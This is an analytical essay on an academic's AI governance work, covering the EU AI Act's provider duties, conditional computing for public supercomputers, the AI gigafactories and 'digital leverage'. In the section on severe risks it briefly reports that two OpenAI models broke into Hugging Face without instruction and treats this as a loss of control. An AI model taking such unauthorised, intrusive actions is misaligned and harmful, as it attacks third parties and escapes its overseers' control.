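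EU law now gives developers another reason. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. It lists refusal training as one such safeguard, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, usually by changing its weights.

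### The AI Act's duties for model providers

When Ferrari finished the chapter in December 2023, it was unclear whether the AI Act would cover foundation models. Germany and France had suggested exempting the companies that provide them. Ferrari feared that the models' owners would then avoid accountability, while smaller European companies using the models would bear the cost of compliance. He also expected OpenAI to use ChatGPT's popularity against regulators, much as Uber had used customer petitions. He noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the company might leave the EU.

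The final Act covers the models under the name "general-purpose AI models". OpenAI stayed in the EU and, like Google and Microsoft, signed the voluntary code of practice for model providers, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out providers' basic duties, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. They must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

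The required documentation matches the five layers fairly well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the data and how the provider filtered it. For the most powerful models, providers must also describe any fine-tuning. However, these are all descriptions, so an official learns what the provider reports about the training data but does not see the data. Ferrari had also expected the Act to require lower energy consumption, but the documentation only has to include a known or estimated figure.

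The AI Office has to open an evaluation before it can examine a model directly. It can open one when the documents are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or when it is investigating a serious risk. Under Article 92, the European Commission can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not name weights or training data.

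The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation, but the article gives other researchers no right to take part. Confidentiality rules also cover providers' documents. The public gets little beyond the summary of training content, so the Act provides for official inspection much more than for the "public inspectability" that Ferrari and his co-authors wanted.

Providers of open-source models are also exempt from preparing the technical documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary of training content. But someone who downloads the weights cannot read the training data from them, so the AI Office may know less about the data for these models than for closed ones.

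On modification, Ferrari had quoted a 2023 draft that would have required developers to build in safeguards against illegal content. Article 53 contains no such general duty, although the 2026 ban on intimate images covers some of that content. Article 93 instead allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is strong, but the provider has to work out which layer to change.

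The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models, which partly addresses Ferrari's concern about these companies.

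The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but it left the basic duties of model providers in place. It also allows these providers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to change training data to correct bias, one of the reasons Ferrari gave for changing it.

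The Act regulates the models more than the industry around them. In the chapter after Ferrari's, Lisanne Hummel argues that it largely neglects big technology companies' power over AI development. Providers have to report how much computing power they used to train a model, but reporting it does not make them less dependent on the companies that own the computers.

### Extinction and other severe risks

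Ferrari ends his chapter by arguing that oversight must be grounded in the material properties of AI systems, "not in speculative ideas about human extinction". He thinks companies use terms like "superintelligence" to influence policymakers, and that such talk makes AI seem like a force nobody can escape. He argues that seeing AI systems as carriers of existential risk leaves no room for democratic negotiation. He would rather regulators dealt with what they can observe, inspect and modify.

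The point about companies is plausible, but his evidence for it is weak. He cites a 2023 *Time* article in which Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act. OpenAI told officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, so the company was playing down the danger.

The rules for a technology can still be negotiated when its risks are severe. Ferrari compares AI with aircraft, whose components regulators must approve before an aircraft can enter the market. Regulators are this strict because a crash can kill hundreds of people. When a democracy decides that a technology is too dangerous to allow, that is also a negotiation.

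The AI Act is an example of how this can work. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's list of such risks includes loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological incidents (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Gstrein and colleagues note, and the member states then approved it.

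In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. Soares reports that experts saw the incident as both a loss of control and a use of AI for a cyberattack. Loss of control is no longer only speculation, and lawmakers had provided for it before it happened. But a break-in at one company does not show that human extinction is likely.

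The incident also exposes a gap in the five layers, which describe what a model consists of and how its developer made it. An inspector could read the data, the code and the weights and still not know that the model would attack another company. To find that out, someone has to run the model and test its behaviour, as Article 55 requires.

The incident does, however, support Ferrari on observability. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine a company for ignoring it.

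## Public AI infrastructure and European dependence: work since 2024

Since 2024 Ferrari has mainly studied the computers that AI models run on. He asks what European governments should get in return for funding AI infrastructure such as supercomputers.

Ferrari is still Assistant Professor in Cultural AI at Utrecht, where he leads a special interest group on the geopolitics of digital infrastructure. The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society, lists him as a guest researcher in its Working with AI group for June 2026.

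The Dutch Research Council funds his current project, *Conditional Computing*, with a Veni, a grant for promising young researchers. The grant is worth up to €320,000 over three years, according to Utrecht University's *33 Utrecht researchers receive Veni grant*. That announcement is undated, but Ferrari almost certainly won the grant in 2025. His Centre for Digital Humanities profile from January 2025 does not mention it, and another winner announced their own grant that July in *I'm receiving a Veni research grant* (2025).

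### From regulating models to building capacity

Ferrari's work began to change direction while EU lawmakers were still finishing the AI Act. In *The age of digital democracy*, Ferrari (2024) repeated his thesis's criticism of the focus on misinformation, which he said obscured structural problems such as digital monopolies.

He had been gathering evidence on those monopolies with the media scholars Fernando van der Vlist and Anne Helmond. In *Big AI*, published in *Big Data & Society*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) examined the partnerships, acquisitions and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and then all their cloud products. They found that each company offered infrastructure, models and applications together, along with a marketplace where other firms could sell AI products. They call this merging of AI with the largest technology companies "Big AI".

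The article gives a fuller inventory than Ferrari's thesis but relies on the same kind of public documents, so its evidence has the same limits. Its example of dependence is an Amazon cloud failure in June 2023 that disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit. The failure shows how many organisations rely on one cloud, but not how many do so for AI.

In *The infrastructural state*, a conference paper from that July, Ferrari (2024) proposed treating large-scale AI computing as a public utility, as he and his co-authors had already suggested for foundation models. His example of state-funded computing was MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona that cost €202 million. He framed the case for a utility in three ways: private dominance stifles competition, problems in the infrastructure affect everything built on it, and state support can produce innovation. He also recognised that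 computing differs from water or electricity. Unlike a water main, which can last for decades, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a public owner has to keep buying new ones.

In *Generative AI Governance*, a call for papers for a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society*, Ferrari and Kuai (2023) widened the meaning of AI governance to include governance by workplaces and institutions as well as by states. They cited the 2023 Hollywood labour disputes, in which the use of generative AI was a major issue.

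The special issue came out in April 2026. Joanne Kuai, a media researcher now at RMIT University in Melbourne, and Ferrari called their introduction "Generative AI governance: from regulatory design to institutional reordering". In their announcement, *New Special Issue on Generative AI Governance in iCS*, Kuai and Ferrari (2026) argue that governance also involves institutional power, platform rules, labour struggles and public accountability. One article treats the Hollywood writers' strikes as worker-led AI governance, and another covers data annotation in China.

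This recalls Ferrari's early work on couriers who organised to have a platform's rules rewritten. Like his definition of a fissure, it is too broad, because almost any dispute about AI could count as governance. But the wider view allows for his main proposal, in which governments would influence AI through what they buy and whom they allow to use it.

### Conditional computing

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch set out this proposal in a chapter of Bria, Ryan and colleagues' *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (2024), a policy study from two social-democratic foundations. "Conditional computing" means that public investments in AI come with clear conditions on how people develop and use it. The three contrast it with "relentless computing", which treats AI as an end in itself.

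They were reacting to the risks that European public money would mostly benefit American suppliers such as Nvidia, and that the AI race was speculative and might never justify the spending. They described AI's economic benefits as "perceived – rather than evidence-based". This now looks too dismissive, since customers pay billions a year for AI services, although the spending on data centres could still prove excessive. The case for conditions holds either way, and if AI is valuable, the public has all the more reason to ask for a share of the value.

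The conditions would apply both when a government buys the equipment and when others use it. The paper's example for procurement is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and uses AMD chips, whose programming software is open source, unlike Nvidia's CUDA. A small company that wanted time on a public supercomputer might have to protect personal data, avoid discrimination and limit its environmental impact. It might also have to share the benefits, for example by offering affordable access to its application or contributing to public research.

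LUMI shows that a public supercomputer can combine clean energy with open software. But AMD is also an American company, so buying its chips reduced dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States.

The precedents for conditions on use are less convincing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government's investment in the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine came with a not-for-profit model. The authors see the same approach in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which suggested giving small companies public computing in return for shares or royalties. However, these bargains are nearly opposite, and a government has to choose between them. In the vaccine deal the company gave up profit to keep the price low, while under Draghi's plan the state would gain most from companies that made large profits.

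The case of Mistral, a French AI company, shows why conditions on public computing might be needed and why they might fail. Mistral ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The authors take this as a warning against giving start-ups public computing without rules on commercialisation or partnerships. But Leonardo also runs on Nvidia chips, so the move to CoreWeave did not change Mistral's chip supplier. Stricter conditions might also have led Mistral to move to CoreWeave sooner.

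The main objection to conditional computing is that conditions make public computing less attractive, and it is already small compared with what private companies offer. The authors reply that the EU cannot win a spending race and should compete on a different basis. They also argue that the EU is a major buyer and can use its market power to make suppliers accept its criteria. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that EU spending is tiny beside that of the big technology companies. Nvidia has little reason to change its software for a small customer. The argument would be stronger if European governments, universities and companies bought together.

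Another objection is that public bodies may back the wrong technology. The authors want governments to fund research into alternatives to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. They mention xLSTM, from a German start-up, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure and might use less energy. They admit that experimental designs may not scale as well as the leading models, so a government could spend years supporting one that fails. Small grants to many projects would limit the damage, and the authors recommend open calls for research. But they do not explain how officials would decide when to stop funding a failing project.

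They do not name one body that would set the conditions either, and mostly refer to the EU and its member states. Their most concrete model is AI-BOOST, a competition in which a committee chose four start-ups to share €1 million and eight million hours of chip time, equivalent to about 900 chips running for a year. The winning projects included translation for Baltic and Slavic languages and an analysis of hate speech. *What the European Commission's focus on AI industrial policy means*, published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, is more specific about who should take part. It proposes that civil society, trade unions and affected communities help write the conditions.

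The Veni project is meant to turn the idea into a usable framework. Ferrari wants to find out what allows public value and competitiveness to coexist, using a national pilot study and an analysis of AI facilities across the EU. According to its summary, the project will identify "win-win scenarios", but it will be more useful if it also identifies the cases in which a government has to choose between the two goals.

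### The comparison with research funding

In the 2026 lecture *The Governance of Transformers*, Ferrari compares conditional computing with a funding rule familiar to scientists. Many funders require research data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR), and researchers who do not comply get no money. He asks why funding for AI infrastructure should not work the same way.

Data can follow the FAIR principles without being open to everyone. A hospital, for example, can restrict access to patients' records as long as other researchers can find out that the data exist and how to apply for them. A condition on AI could similarly require a company to let approved researchers examine a model without making the model public.

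Access to Europe's public supercomputers already comes with some conditions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), users must belong to an organisation in the EU or another participating state, and research projects get free access but must meet publication requirements. Ferrari's proposal therefore extends this practice from scientists to companies and from publication to a wider set of public values.

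The comparison has two limits. First, it is fairly easy to check whether a data set has a description and a licence, but much harder to check whether an AI system promotes equality or democracy. Ferrari acknowledges part of this problem when he says there is no framework for judging whether public AI investments benefit society, and calls for a benchmark. Second, funders have less bargaining power over companies, because most scientists cannot do their research without a funder, whereas a company with private investors can refuse public money.

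### Three problems and three kinds of ownership

The lecture describes three problems for AI governance in the EU. The first is foreign ownership of the chips, clouds and software that AI depends on. Ferrari notes that none of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers uses EU processor technology, so large public computing projects end up subsidising Nvidia. Foreign governments can also restrict chip exports.

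The second problem is that public funding may serve private interests. Ferrari says "sovereign AI", meaning AI under European control, is not a socially beneficial purpose in itself. A European company could use a European data centre for something of no public value.

The third is geopolitical trade-offs. EU laws on digital services, digital markets and AI have become part of trade conflicts. European developers also face what Ferrari calls a dilemma. American technology lets them work quickly but exposes them to political pressure. A European alternative would need state subsidies, and developers would have to change how they work and accept a difference in capability.

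He then compares three ways to own AI infrastructure.

| Owner | What the public controls | Main drawback, according to Ferrari |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purchasing, access and terms of use, to the greatest extent possible | Risk of a planned economy |
| Public and private | Purchasing and use, but only partly, because investors bring licences, supplier lock-in and profit expectations | Conflict between public and private values |
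| Private | Neither purchasing nor use, and no long-term say in governance | Shareholders' interests decide |

Public ownership gives a state less control over purchasing than the comparison suggests. A state that owns an entire data centre still has to buy the chips, and the first problem Ferrari identifies is that Europe does not make them. The main advantage of public ownership is that the state can decide who may use the machines.

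This also creates the danger of a planned economy, because officials would ration a scarce resource and might favour well-connected applicants or fashionable projects. Ferrari names the risk in the lecture but offers no remedy. In the 2024 chapter, he and his co-authors wrote that careful management of computing was necessary in the climate crisis and not "a nod to a planned economy approach". That is a reason to ration computing, but it doesn't explain how public officials would do it well.

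### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has two programmes where these ideas can be tested. AI factories are public supercomputing centres that serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. According to the 2024 chapter, their funding was €2.1 billion, intended mainly to upgrade nine existing supercomputers. AI gigafactories are much larger facilities for training the most advanced models, and the European Commission announced plans for five in 2025.

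In the lecture, Ferrari compares about 25,000 chips for 15 AI factories and 100,000 for five gigafactories with more than 1.3 million for Meta and more than a million for OpenAI. Both EU figures are for single sites, although they look like totals in the lecture. The Council of the European Union refers to 25,000 chips in the *largest* AI factory and more than 100,000 in *each* gigafactory. Five gigafactories would therefore have over 500,000 chips, nearly 40% of the figure for Meta rather than 8%.

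The correction makes the planned gap smaller, but the EU is still years behind. Meta and OpenAI said they aimed to reach their totals by the end of 2025. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou write in *The AI Gigafactory* (2026) that the gigafactories will probably not open before 2028. When they wrote this, in June 2026, the EU had not yet chosen the sites.

Gigafactories belong to Ferrari's mixed category. The legal change that allows the EU to invest in them took effect on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). According to *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*, by the European think tank Open Future, the EU may pay at most 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match its share. Private partners pay the rest and all the running costs.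 The Council estimates that each gigafactory will cost €3–5 billion, so the EU would contribute at most about €510–850 million to each.

Access depends on how much each side has paid. If the states contribute only the minimum, the public side will control about a third of the computing. The regulation gives priority to public bodies, companies in EU-funded research projects, and smaller firms. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), it also excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain. EU officials have mainly used such terms for Chinese companies like Huawei. Excluding them may improve security, but it leaves the gigafactories even more dependent on American chips.

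These conditions cover who may supply and use a gigafactory, but not what the users do there. Ferrari's framework would add conditions on what they do, and these could in principle cover the private share as well, since the whole project depends on public support. But private investors who pay two-thirds of the capital cost can demand freedom in return, or invest elsewhere.

Ferrari criticised the plan at an expert roundtable in Amsterdam in March 2026. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou report that he called it "a spectacle" and said the EU was building gigafactories so that politicians could claim to be doing something about AI. He also argued that the EU was betting on large Transformer-based language models and might shut out smaller models and other designs. This argument is more persuasive for neuromorphic computing, which needs different hardware, than for xLSTM, which runs on the same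 kind of chips as a Transformer.

All four experts at the roundtable doubted that European industry wanted enough computing to justify the gigafactories. If they are right, strict conditions could drive away some of the few customers, but there would also be less reason to build facilities this large. The panel agreed that democratic institutions should first identify uses that serve the public and then decide how much computing to provide. That order makes sense for hospitals or schools, which can say what they need, but it is harder to follow in research, where people often discover a machine's uses after they get access to it.

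### Digital leverage

Ferrari's most recent concept is digital leverage. In his Weizenbaum profile, he defines it as power that actors gain by holding positions in AI production "that others must pass through or negotiate with". He contrasts it with digital sovereignty, which often treats dependence as an existing problem that a state should reduce or repair. Digital leverage is about how actors create that dependence. His example is dominant AI models, which others build products on.

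A government that wanted more sovereignty might replace an American cloud with a European one, while a government that wanted leverage would look for something American companies needed from Europe and might accept dependence on them for the rest.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a related argument in 2019 under the name "weaponized interdependence". They showed how states can exploit central points in global networks, such as the system banks use for international payments. Ferrari puts more emphasis on how companies and states come to control such points, continuing his thesis work on how Amazon, Google and Microsoft drew developers into their systems.

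Leverage also helps explain when conditional computing could work. Mistral could leave Leonardo because it had alternatives. A public supercomputer would have more leverage over its users if it offered something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as secure access to health records or a large archive in a minority language.

Europe already has one very strong source of leverage in AI production, the Dutch company ASML, but European governments are not entirely free to use it. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Nvidia's suppliers cannot do without it. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, and some of the machines' essential parts come from the United States.
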